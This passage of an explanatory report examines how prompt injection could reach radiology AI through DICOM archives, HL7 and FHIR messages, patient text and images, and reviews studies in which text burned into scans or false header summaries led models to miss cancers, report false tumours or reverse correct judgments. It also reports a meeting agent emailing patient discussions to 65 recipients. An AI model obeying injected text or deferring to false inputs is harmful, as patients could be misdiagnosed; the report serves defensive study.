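DCMTK accounts for much of the problem because so many other products contain it. It ran on 1,477 of the Danish servers and 44% of TrendAI's. Huq and Alves count 14 published flaws in it between 2020 and 2025, eight of them critical or high in severity. One from 2022 could let an attacker write files to parts of the server that should be off limits. In January 2026 about 700 servers still ran versions old enough to have a serious 2022 flaw, and the researchers saw no sign that those servers were being updated in the following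 months.

Another 420 servers ran the newest release available in January, but that release had its own serious flaw, which became public in the spring. Some operators installed the fix quickly.

CERT/CC's *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* (2026) describes nine flaws in Orthanc, a free image archive that hospitals and researchers use. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, published it on 9 April. Simon Weber and Volker Schönefeld of the company Machine Spirits had found the flaws, most of which arose because Orthanc relied too much on the metadata in incoming files and web requests. An attacker could use them to crash the server or read fragments of its memory, possibly including parts of other patients' images, and in the worst case might run programs on it. CERT/CC also warned that a malicious file might stay in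 the archive and cause trouble again when the software next processed it. The developers fixed all nine flaws in version 1.12.11.

A crash or a memory leak doesn't let an attacker show misleading text to a model. A bug that lets an attacker run programs on the server could, but that attacker could also encrypt the archive, steal it or replace the scans, and inserting text for the AI would be among the milder harms. The bugs therefore mainly support the view that hospitals should put ordinary security first.

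An older weakness in Orthanc is more relevant to injection. According to Huq and Alves, versions before 1.5.8 left authentication off by default when an administrator allowed remote access, so any outsider who could connect could read or change records. The cause was a poor default setting, and radiology has long had weaknesses of this kind. In 2021 HC3 blamed default passwords, hard-coded passwords, and missing authentication in third-party software. Five years later, two of the products in the Danish laboratory still had control panels protected only by a default password.

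Bugs and bad defaults also spread because many sites run the same software. Huq and Alves found that 44% of exposed servers fall into groups with identical software responses, so a method that works on one server may work on hundreds.

### A scan that is also a program

In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz of the security company Cylera showed that a DICOM file can also be a working computer program. Every DICOM file begins with a short block that the standard allows to hold anything. Pathology departments, for example, use this freedom to make slide images that open in both DICOM software and ordinary image software (OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-11687*, a copy of the official vulnerability record). Picado Ortiz used the same freedom to hide malware. Cylera stressed that the scan remained intact, so doctors could keep using it for diagnosis without noticing anything.

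Assessments of the flaw's severity differed. The vulnerability record refers to "system-wide compromise" because hospitals share such files constantly. The US agency CISA said in its alert, *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, that an attacker needed local access and could not exploit the flaw remotely. The standard's own security group made a similar point in a statement, DICOM (2019). Someone would have to persuade a user to run the file as a program, or a second attacker already inside the network would have to start it. Viewing the scan is not enough. The finding is therefore less alarming than the first headlines suggested, though users do sometimes open unsafe files.

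NEMA's *DICOM PS3.10 2024c* (2024) now suggests that software clean the opening block, search the file for programs and check that its fields have the right format. An archive may take these precautions when a file arrives, when it leaves, or not at all. The manufacturer decides and only has to document the choice.

These checks do little against prompt injection because, as with FHIR validation, a misleading sentence in a text field is valid data. It is also easier for an attacker to use than the 2019 malware, because nobody has to run it. If the hospital's software passes the text to a model, the model will process it in normal operation.

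### Discs, transfers and suppliers

An archive with no connection to the public internet still takes in outside files, because patients move between clinics. Many bring earlier scans on a CD or DVD, and staff copy the images into the PACS so that the radiologist can compare them with the new ones. This is probably the simplest way for an outsider to get a file into a hospital archive, because it requires no break-in and the hospital has a reason to want the file.

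The official advice on discs dates from the malware scare. DICOM told hospitals to scan discs for viruses and to stop the import computer from running programs on them. CISA recommended similar checks on all portable media if hospitals could not install antivirus software on the imaging system. These measures are sensible and cheap, but they don't involve reading the text in the files.

An attack by disc has drawbacks. It affects one patient at a time, and it leaves a trail because someone has to hand over the disc, which carries the patient's name. These drawbacks would matter to a criminal gang looking for many victims, but perhaps not to someone who wanted to change their own result, for example for an insurance claim. Discs also bring in markings, abbreviations and mistakes made outside the receiving hospital, which is a daily concern for anyone more worried about ordinary labels and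 notes than about attackers.

Electronic transfers from other hospitals raise the same issue on a larger scale. Under the current DICOM standard, two machines that agree to exchange data are "essentially agreeing to some level of trust" in each other. If a partner clinic has weak security, an intruder there can send files to the hospital through a connection it has good reason to accept. Encryption wouldn't help, because it would correctly confirm that the file came from the partner and that nobody changed it on the way.

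Attackers can also get in through outside companies, as in the SimonMed Imaging attack. According to Rapid7's 2026 report, supplier connections and remote access for clinical staff extend a hospital's network beyond its buildings, often without anyone keeping a complete list of them. A supplier that services scanners or hosts the archive may well have permission to write to it, and anyone who steals the supplier's password would then have the same permission.

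Some hospitals and practices have outside companies run their archives. According to Yazdanmehr, many medical institutions now use cloud servers, and lack of knowledge or a wrong setting often leaves these open to the public. BornCity's *DICOM protocol* reports that many sites don't know their data is exposed. The companies they hire don't always know either. In 2019 ProPublica told Offsite Image, an archiving company in Denver, that more than 340,000 of its records were vulnerable. Its technology consultant said "we were just never even aware" it could happen. The company then fixed its servers, which held records from both doctors and veterinarians.

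## Can messages and patient records be altered on the way?

A model that drafts reports may take in the doctor's order, lab results and earlier notes as well as images, and these texts often travel as HL7 messages. Anyone who gets between two hospital systems can usually change an HL7 v2 message easily, but they have to break in first. Referring doctors and patients can add text to the patient's record without breaking in, through a referral letter or a patient form.

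### What HL7 v2 leaves to the hospital

The designers of HL7 v2 assumed a closed network with no malicious devices, according to *Is There a Doctor in The House?*, HITB's summary of a security conference talk. The standard's text on security still fits that assumption. HL7 reproduces the text on its wiki and notes that the wording did not change from version 2.5 to 2.9. The standard leaves authentication and confidentiality to the sending and receiving applications, prescribes no encryption, and provides no way to enforce a hospital's own access rules.

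The standard doesn't define an audit trail either, so a hospital can trace who handled a message only if its software keeps a log. Version 2.9 supports an electronic signature when a doctor completes a chart, but it has no general signature that would confirm where data came from and prevent later changes to it. It also has no messages for tracking whether anyone validated the data that a person or machine supplied.

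HL7 v2 messages can carry the sender's login credentials in an optional segment added in version 2.6. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, the German study of exposed medical servers, describes this as the standard's only security feature.

Hospitals can encrypt their messages with TLS, but the German researchers point out that the benefit may not outweigh the risk inside the building. An expired certificate can cut the connection between medical devices, with unpredictable results for patients. Their argument is reasonable as long as no attacker gets onto the internal network.

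### Altered blood tests in a laboratory

In August 2018, Christian Dameff, Jeffrey Tully and Maxwell Bland, two doctors and a computer scientist from the University of California, showed at the Black Hat conference that an attacker could alter test results in transit. UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes the attack. The three built a small network of laboratory devices, computers and servers rather than attack a real hospital. They ran blood and urine tests on it, intercepted the results, changed them and sent them on to a medical records system.

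The team altered normal blood results to look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes, in one case and dangerously low potassium in another. The standard treatment for either condition could kill a healthy person. Bland automated the changes so that the tool could handle large amounts of data. The team did not release the tool to the public.

This was a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker's computer sits between two systems and can change each message before passing it on. UC San Diego calls the attack remote, and the attacker doesn't need to touch the laboratory equipment. But the attacker does need to be on the hospital's internal network, on the path between the laboratory and the record system, and the demonstration began with the attacker already there.

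The study therefore showed that a record system can accept altered results without any sign of a problem. It didn't measure how many hospitals leave this path unprotected, or how often their security staff would notice an intruder on it. It also didn't involve doctors treating real patients, and a doctor whose patient looks well might repeat a surprising blood test before starting an insulin drip. The researchers said the weaknesses were already known, and their contribution was to use clinical knowledge to show how much harm these could do.

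The attack didn't involve an AI model, and it changed facts, so it would have misled a careful doctor too. HL7 messages also carry free text, which the standard protects no better than numbers. An attacker in this position could presumably alter a written comment that a model later reads, though the team didn't try it. But an attacker who can fake a potassium result or control the image archive has little need for prompt injection. The team mainly recommended an ordinary security measure, dividing hospital networks so that each device can communicate with only one server.

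### Flaws in monitors and interface engines

Sometimes the weakness is in the device that writes the message. CISA's advisory *Innokas Yhtymä Oy Vital Signs Monitor* covers flaws in the VC150, a monitor from a Finnish company. In versions before 1.7.15, a person with physical access to the monitor could add their own data to the HL7 messages it sent. The advisory's technical details limit this flaw to attackers who are physically close, although its heading lists the monitor's flaws as remotely exploitable. Researchers at the German security firm ERNW found the HL7 flaw and first described it in April 2020, and CISA published its advisory in January 2021. The manufacturer released a fix. CISA knew of no public exploits, and the manufacturer identified no patient harm, according to ERNW's blog, Insinuator.

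An attacker at the bedside has simpler ways to hurt someone, so this flaw was probably never a large danger. It resembles prompt injection in that the monitor failed to keep input data separate from the structure of the message. The manufacturer could fix this because HL7 v2, unlike ordinary language, has a fixed grammar that software can check values against.

Interface engines are a much better target because they are already allowed to change everything that passes through them. BankInfoSecurity's *NextGen Mirth Connect Flaws Expose Downstream System Logins* reports that hundreds of organisations in more than 40 countries use Mirth Connect, the engine described earlier. In versions before 4.4.1, an attacker could run programs on a Mirth server without logging in, according to NIST's *CVE-2023-43208 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw. The flaw existed because NextGen's fix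 for an earlier one was incomplete.

Attackers did exploit this flaw. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 May 2024 and set a deadline of 10 June for fixing the software or taking it out of use. About a week later, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* (2024) warned of attacks and gave its severity as 9.8 out of 10. The CISA data reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2023-43208 (GCVE-0-2023-43208)* lists the flaw as known to have been used in ransomware campaigns.

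None of these entries mentions an altered message. Criminals who controlled the hospital's message traffic could have rewritten it, but the only recorded use of that control is extortion. This is some evidence of what attackers want, but it isn't conclusive, because a hospital may never notice one changed sentence, unlike a ransom demand.

On 10 September 2026, CISA issued an advisory on three more flaws in Mirth Connect, which the researcher Abhinav Agarwal had found with AI agents. The most serious, as described in The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect*, could let a logged-in user obtain the stored passwords for connected systems. The other two could expose files on the server or stall it. CISA had received no reports of exploitation at the time.

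NextGen, the company behind Mirth Connect, fixed all three in version 4.7.2, but the update won't be easy for every hospital to install. BankInfoSecurity notes that the flaws also affect version 4.5.2, the last one NextGen released as open source before moving to a commercial licence. Hospitals that still run the free version will presumably have to buy the new one or repair the old one themselves. Others may not know they have the engine. Agarwal told The HIPAA Journal that "a hospital may not see the name Mirth anywhere on the product it bought", because other companies resell it or build it into their own software.

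Record systems have flaws of their own, and attackers can exploit them quickly. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free record system. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that in November 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws in the system within 24 hours of their publication. Decoy OpenEMR servers set up by the security company VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks in under three weeks, all from 12 internet addresses, according to *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). The attackers stole database passwords and installed backdoors so that they could return.

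A stolen database password may well allow someone to rewrite patients' notes. The decoys presumably held no real patients' notes worth changing, so they couldn't show whether these attackers would have done that.

### HL7 systems on the open internet

An attacker wouldn't need to break into the internal network if the HL7 system accepted messages from the internet. The German researchers looked for such systems in October 2025. A careless test message could have changed a patient's record, so they sent only a patient lookup request, using the surname Spock to make a match unlikely.

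The researchers found 917 HL7 endpoints (an endpoint is one service at one address) on 897 machines. None of the endpoints showed signs of real authentication, though 14 seemed to check the name of the sender or receiver. Only two supported encryption. More than half of the machines also ran a DICOM service, which the researchers attribute to image archives commonly having both kinds of interface. Some of these endpoints may therefore be another way into the archives discussed in the previous section.

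Only 30 endpoints appeared to process the request, and 677 clearly did not, mostly because they don't support lookups. The researchers conclude that exposed HL7 systems are unlikely to leak much data. They worry more about alteration, because HL7 v2 exists mainly to send new data to other systems. They "assume that data could be manipulated on almost all endpoints".

That is an inference from the missing checks, because the team never tried to change anything. It is probably right for many of these systems, but some may accept only certain types of message, or set aside messages about patients they can't identify, so the number an outsider could write to is unknown.

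It's also unclear how many of these systems belong to hospitals. The researchers avoided looking at patient data for ethical reasons, so they couldn't separate working systems from test servers and honeypots. They notified the operators of 5,806 exposed machines of all kinds, including DICOM servers, and 26 people answered their questionnaire. Thirteen of them volunteered that their system was a honeypot. Honeypot operators may be more likely to answer such an email, so half is not a fair estimate for the whole group, but the share may still be considerable.

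Attackers may not have been looking for HL7 systems anyway. The same team ran its own honeypot for nine months, until August 2025, and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests but none for HL7 or FHIR. The server didn't pretend to belong to a hospital, so this is stronger evidence against broad internet scanning for HL7 or FHIR than against an attack on a chosen hospital.

### How much FHIR improves matters

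Hospitals can protect FHIR with the tools that banks and shops use for their websites. FHIR also has its own login method, SMART on FHIR. This builds on OAuth 2, the system that lets people give an app limited access to an online account without sharing their password. Researchers at UC San Diego recommended FHIR in 2018 because it would allow encrypted communication inside hospitals.

In the German scan, FHIR servers were more likely to offer encryption than the older systems, but most still did not. About 33% offered it, compared with under 5% of DICOM endpoints and 0.2% of HL7 endpoints.

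Of 1,477 FHIR endpoints, 225 or 242 (the paper gives both figures) also returned their patient counts without requiring a login, and the researchers assume that the records were accessible too. The counts totaled 2.1 million patients, but three endpoints accounted for 80% of them, and some entries may be duplicates or test data.

Of the 444 FHIR endpoints that advertised no login method, 149 allowed access to patient data, compared with three of the 62 that advertised one. FHIR's security therefore seems to work fairly well when somebody turns it on. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because public test servers with invented patients have no reason to require a login.

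These figures cover only read access. The team didn't try to create or change a record, and a FHIR server can be set up to let strangers read records but not write them.

A login gives little protection if the software around it has flaws. *OpenEMR advisories cover portal, fax and FHIR flaws* (Ferris, 2026) lists three flaws in OpenEMR that exposed patient records, one each in the patient portal, the fax and text-message module, and the FHIR interface. OpenEMR's developers have released fixes. Here too, the reported danger was that outsiders could read records, not change them.

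### Text that needs no break-in

Even a perfectly secured record system has to accept text from outsiders, because doctors need it. Family doctors write referral letters, other hospitals send discharge summaries, and patients describe symptoms in the hospital's online portal, fill in questionnaires before appointments, or upload reports from clinics abroad. The software may check who the sender is, but these senders pass because they have permission to write. Access controls don't check whether the text is true, or whether its author meant it for a doctor or a machine.

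A patient who wants a particular diagnosis has always been able to exaggerate to the doctor. If a model reads the portal messages, the patient can also try to influence the model, without any technical skill. But patients can usually write only about themselves, and a referring clinic only about the patients it sends. Neither can normally change a lab result or a note that someone else wrote. Their names are also on what they write, and a member of staff may read it first.

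Most of these writers mean no harm, but their mistakes can spread through the records. Suppose the patient with the lung nodule writes in a questionnaire that a doctor once called it harmless. The clinic doctor, short of time, types "known benign nodule" into the notes. The same words go into the next CT order as part of the reason for the scan, and an HL7 message carries them to the radiology department. They may then appear in the clinical history at the top of the radiologist's report, which goes back to the record and on to the family doctor. The statement now appears in several documents under the names of two or three doctors, so it looks better supported than it is. A model that reads all of them has no easy way to detect that the statement has only one source, the patient's memory of a conversation.

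Copying makes this worse. Doctors often start a new note by copying and editing the previous one, which saves time and keeps a long history together. But copying also preserves old errors, and the copied text takes on the new note's date and author.

A doctor writing a summary would probably leave out a sentence that gives orders to a computer, or ask why it was there. The doctor would keep a false but plausible remark about the patient's history, because a summary should contain that kind of detail. Plausible false statements may therefore spread further through a record than commands do. Scanned letters, imported documents and notes copied whole are exceptions, because they keep every word of the original, including any commands.

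Such a remark is hard to correct later. HL7 v2 lets a laboratory send a corrected result, but version 2.9 has no messages for tracking corrections and amendments to patients' information, according to the passage that HL7 reproduces. If the clinic doctor corrects the mistake about the nodule in the note, the copies in the order, the radiology report and the family doctor's files will still contain it unless someone corrects each one.

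## Which text and images the model actually reads

A false remark about a lung nodule can appear in four documents without affecting an AI-drafted report if the drafting software never receives them. The same is true of a sentence added to a scan. There is little published evidence on which text and images the software receives. Companies announce what their products find and how much time they save, but seldom list all of the model's inputs. Researchers who study injection usually give the text to the model themselves.

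### What hospitals run in late 2026

Most approved imaging AI probably can't follow written instructions, because it only analyses images. Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA authorised up to 2025 (AuntMinnie, *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*). Companies validate most radiology tools on how well they detect or diagnose a single finding (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The output is typically a score or a mark on the image.

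*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes two models at the Montreal Heart Institute, CathEF and DeepRV, that use X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the left and right sides of the heart pump. A label in the video might distort their estimates, but the models would process it only as a pattern of pixels.

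A hospital can't always tell from the marketing which kind of model it has bought. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA cleared the product to detect and locate abnormalities, which doesn't require written input, even though the term "foundation model" might suggest a chatbot.

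Report-drafting models are more likely to process text. As of June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any American model that drafts reports directly from images, but Palmer reports that radiology practices were already using such models in studies approved by ethics boards. One is Cognita CXR, which Hall (2026) describes as a VLM in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. Another is Aidoc's First Read. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc's drafting feature would cover more than 100 findings, although the FDA's breakthrough designation applies to only four life-threatening ones.

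In June, South Korea's regulator approved M4CXR, which drafts reports on 41 types of chest X-ray finding (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*). By September, two university hospitals had installed it and a third had signed a contract, according to *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution* (Kim, 2026).

| System | Status | Known input |
|---|---|---|
| CathEF and DeepRV | In use in Montreal | Angiogram video |
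| DeepHealth's chest X-ray detector | FDA-cleared, September 2026 | Chest X-ray |
| M4CXR | Approved and in hospitals in South Korea | Chest X-ray |
| Cognita CXR and Aidoc's First Read | In US research studies, June 2026 | Chest X-ray |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Investigational | Current and earlier images, clinical history, earlier reports |
| HOPPR Presto | On sale | Findings from other AI models |
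| DeepHealth Reporting Pro | Launched June 2026 | Dictation, AI findings, measurements |
| GE HealthCare's InteleOrchestrator Clarity | Announced November 2026 | Earlier information about the patient, among other things |

The table lists only the inputs that companies or reporters mention, so a product may well take in more. For example, a chest X-ray model could also receive the patient's age or the reason for the exam, even if the press release doesn't mention it.

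Some commercial products write from words and measurements without interpreting the scan themselves. Reporting software is spreading quickly. Rad AI expects its reporting tools to reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). The company's projection counts customers who have chosen the software, some of whom may not have started using it. Still, in ordinary American practice, a model is probably more likely to receive misleading text from a report or dictation than from the pixels of a scan.

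### Text drawn into the image

Pixels are the surest route into a model that interprets scans, because the model can't work without them. Text burned into the image reaches the model with the rest of the picture unless an earlier step crops or masks it.

Developers can keep text on a scan from reaching the model that writes the report by using a separate model to analyze the image. In *MIRROR* (2026), a research design for drafting reports, an image classifier turns the scan into a list of likely findings and their locations. A language model then writes the report from that list and never receives the image. A sentence on the scan might still cause classifier errors, but it can't reach the language model as a sentence. However, the language model can also receive the doctor's reason for the exam, which is free text and could contain an injected prompt.

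The medical images that researchers use to test models often contain extra text or marks. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited six collections of multiple-choice medical questions with pictures. Automated screening of 13,940 images found leftover text in 5,645 (about 40%) and manual marks or overlays, such as arrows and circles, in 4,970. These shares are probably higher than in a hospital archive, because many of the pictures come from teaching material and medical journals, whose editors add arrows to help readers.

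Most of this content doesn't give the answer away. The audit found only 65 high-risk cases in which visible text revealed the answer or strongly narrowed the choice. The team also edited arrows and similar hints out of 200 images and compared the models' answers before and after. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 percentage points of accuracy and one of the Qwen models lost 3.75, while some other models often mentioned the marks but did almost as well without them. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a mark as a possible cue and don't assume that the model depends on it. The marks in this test were helpful hints, and other researchers have measured much larger effects from false or hostile text in images.

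The audit also reports a result on metadata, though not DICOM metadata. The team trained a simple program to guess answers from the options, some facts derived from them and the name of the source collection, without the question or the picture. On one collection it was right 58% of the time, against 20% by chance. Much of its accuracy came from the wording of the options, since correct answers tended to be longer or more specific. The result shows that background information can give a program useful cues, but it's only an analogy for what a model might do with a scan's header.

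### Header fields

Hospital software can use a scan's header without passing it to the model, as the liver-fat system at the University of Pennsylvania does when it selects scans. In Montreal, the software usually checks the archive every 60 seconds, finds eligible studies by their headers, and applies rules to decide which model gets each one. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, 92 of 607 jobs failed there because the study contained no images of the type the model needed. A wrong value in a header could presumably also keep a scan from the right model, but no model would read that value.

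Research models often leave headers out too. *MIRROR* keeps only technical fields and uses one of them to route the scan. *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) describes header information as underused in training medical vision-language models. Its model uses this information during training to give more weight to differences between scans made under similar conditions, but can read a new patient's scan without it.

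This makes it harder to assess Brendan Kelly's warning at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that PDFs can contain prompt injections but DICOM headers are "a particular vulnerability". According to AuntMinnieEurope's account of the session, instructions that no person sees could pass from the metadata straight to a model, which would treat them as legitimate input.

Neither Behrends nor AuntMinnieEurope mentions a test of this. The injection study Behrends cites is Clusmann and colleagues' oncology paper, whose best-known examples are instructions placed in images. Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli, who spoke in the same session, also relied on a study of text in images when she discussed injection with Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

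Before the congress, the preprint of the oncology study, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024), had already listed metadata as a possible carrier for prompt injection, along with essentially any other information a model receives while it runs. That is correct, but nobody has shown that the models hospitals use do receive header text.

No published study appears to have put an instruction in a DICOM header and sent the file through a real or realistically simulated hospital pipeline to see whether the instruction reached the model and how the model responded.

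The closest test is in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026), which examines a check that matters for the patient with the lung nodule. Before software measures growth, someone has to make sure that both sets of CT images cover the same part of the chest. Avelar took 60 pairs of image sets from a US lung screening trial and removed or shifted slices to create faults. Each model first judged a picture of the pair. It also received a one-line header summary that falsely described the pair as complete.

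When Claude Haiku 5.5 got the picture and the false summary together, it accepted only 2% of the faulty pairs that it had rejected from the picture alone. When the summary came after its answer, it reversed 91% of those rejections. For Nemotron-3.5-VL, the figures were 43% and 100%. These results are for the easier of two ways of displaying the scans. A neutral request to confirm reversed none of 1,072 correct rejections, so being asked a second time does not by itself explain the reversals.

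The order matters because an agent may well look at a scan first and query the archive for its details later. When Avelar delivered the false summary as the result of such a query, models still reversed 52% to 99% of their correct rejections, depending on the model and the display. A one-sentence warning that the header might be wrong cut reversals after the model's answer to 9% or less. But it hardly reduced the opposite error, in which a false header led Haiku to reject a good pair.

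So some recent models accept false statements about a header, even when these contradict an image the models had judged correctly. This is decent evidence for the second half of Kelly's claim. It doesn't test the first half, because Avelar wrote the summaries and gave them to the models directly. The summaries contained false facts but no instructions, only one model saw raw header fields, and none of the models came from OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini families.

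Kelly's warning is therefore plausible for any system that passes header text to a general-purpose model, and a hospital building its own tools could do that without much thought. But the warning lacks evidence as a statement about the products hospitals use today. The word "particular" seems wrong given what is known now, because companies say their models read reports and clinical history, but mention headers mostly when describing how software sorts the scans.

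### Earlier reports and attached documents

*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* gives one of the fuller descriptions of a drafting model's inputs: the current image, relevant earlier images, the patient's clinical history and the reports on previous studies. Some of that text may come from outside the hospital. The device is still investigational, but any competing product that compares scans over time will need similar inputs.

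Earlier patient information also reaches models that don't interpret scans. *New Capability for Seamless Reading, Reporting Workflow Now Available* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a new GE HealthCare software layer that summarises a patient's background and helps prepare the report. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model running inside the hospital receives a report and suggests corrections to its content and style. That model receives everything in the report, including any sentence copied from an old referral letter.

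A hospital can't tell from the phrase "prior reports" in a product announcement whether the software also reads attached documents, such as scanned letters stored with the images, so it would have to ask the supplier.

The model may also read text from other AI models, as it does in HOPPR Presto. DeepHealth Reporting Pro combines AI findings with measurements and the radiologist's speech (Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026)). If a label on a scan misleads one of the image models, the writing tool receives the mistake as an ordinary finding, without the label that caused it. This can happen even if the image model is a single-purpose classifier that can't follow instructions.

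### Records that an agent fetches

An agent is a model that plans several steps and carries them out with software tools, for example to search a record or save a note. Developers of an ordinary drafting product decide in advance what the model receives, but an agent selects some of what it reads as it works. The hospital can therefore list what an agent is allowed to open, but can't know in advance which of those items it will open for a given patient.

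Agents are no longer rare in healthcare. The best figures come from a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a security firm with a commercial interest in the subject, reported in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026). The survey found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. These include administrative agents, some of which, such as appointment schedulers, may never open a radiology report. The survey also found that 72% of leaders said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Where that happens, a hospital's list of what its models read would be incomplete.

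Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. Nobody had planned for a model to receive their conversation, but the agent transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

The best evidence on which documents radiology agents open comes from a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six agents invented patient records and asked them to do paperwork, such as preparing the radiology section for a meeting about a cancer patient. For 43 of the 48 scenarios, they also made a version in which one document from a referrer or from outside the department contained a plausible but misleading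 statement. The agents opened that document in 83% of the episodes.

In one case, an agent had to record who knew about a blood clot that a CT scan had found. It spent its first nine steps reading documents, including a report on a chest X-ray from the day before. Nobody had told the agent to use that report, but it then tried to enter the X-ray's finding in the summary for the CT, and a safety rule blocked it.

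The 83% figure may not apply in a real hospital. The records were synthetic and small enough for an agent to read much of their content. A patient with a long illness can have hundreds of documents, and an agent would probably skip most of them. The simulation also used only text, so it doesn't show whether an agent that can open scans would read their headers.

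## Do models obey text placed in medical images?

Since 2024, researchers have tested how models respond to text burned into medical images. Misleading text usually changed the models' answers, often drastically. But nearly all of these models were general-purpose and were answering simple questions, and in a recent test on ordinary documents, most models ignored commands that appeared in a picture.

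### Missed tumours and false alarms

Clusmann and colleagues began with images of 18 patients who had confirmed, easily visible cancers, with three patients for each of six kinds of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, with and without added text meant to make it overlook the cancer. They tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, but dropped Gemini 1.5 because its safety rules kept it from handling radiology images.

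Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more cancers than they did without the attacks. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but its miss rate still rose from 17% to 57%. The models are from 2024, so these scores are out of date, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

A doctor scored every answer. If a model refused to give false information, or admitted that it had left out a finding because of an instruction, the doctor counted the attack as a failure. This scoring is fair when a person reads the whole answer, but software that stored only the finding would drop the admission and record a healthy patient.

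Akbasli and colleagues studied the opposite mistake on a much larger scale. They asked ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 answers. On unaltered scans, the median accuracy was 0.69 and the median specificity, the share of healthy scans that a model correctly clears, was 0.59. When the researchers added a visible radiology report to the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain, which reduced specificity to zero. The median attack success rate was 0.97.

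A false alarm is usually less dangerous than a missed tumour, but it can still lead to more scans, a biopsy and weeks of worry. A radiologist would probably notice a report written across a brain scan, so this result is better evidence of how the models behave than of whether such an attack would work in practice.

There may be less time to notice a problem during surgery. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 short video clips with clear right answers, covering eight tasks such as finding a needle, spotting a polyp and judging the surgeon's skill. In February 2026 they tested four models on the clips, adding false text to either the written question or the video.

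| Model | Accuracy without false text | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Qwen's performance dropped more than that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high in both conditions, although Zhang and colleagues describe o4-mini-high as the most vulnerable. Qwen's figures exclude the 7% of its outputs that it censored. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and occasionally warned that the text didn't match the video, but it was still wrong half the time when the text stayed on screen.

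An injection can make a model miss an emergency or report a false one. On ten clips that showed bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.42 when the added text denied the bleeding. On ten clips without bleeding, it fell from 0.70 to 0.03 when the text claimed there was some.

### How a weak baseline distorts the score

Headlines about these studies tend to quote the attack success rate, and the name sounds more standard than it is. Clusmann and colleagues calculate it by subtracting:

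attack success rate = m₁ − m₀

The added text raised the share of cancers GPT-4o missed from 22% to 89%, an increase of 67 percentage points. For Reka Core, the share rose from 41% to 92%, an increase of 51 points. GPT-4o looks clearly easier to attack by this measure, even though Reka Core missed more cancers with the added text.

Reka Core had a lower attack success rate than GPT-4o because it was worse at reading scans. Before the attack it found 59 of every 100 cancers, and the attack made it miss 51 of those, or 86%. GPT-4o found 78 and missed 67 of them under attack, which is also 86%, so the two models were about equally easy to mislead. A model that found no cancers would have an attack success rate of zero and appear perfectly safe.

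To correct for this, one can divide the increase in the miss rate by the share of cancers the model detected without the text, (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀). This assumes that the model would still miss the cancers it missed without the text, which is probably close enough to true.

| Model | Missed without text | Missed with text | Reported attack success | Share of found cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
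| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |

The correction also reverses the order of the two Claude models. (The paper gives 33% for Claude 3 Opus, although the two miss rates differ by 35 points. The corrected figure uses the miss rates.)

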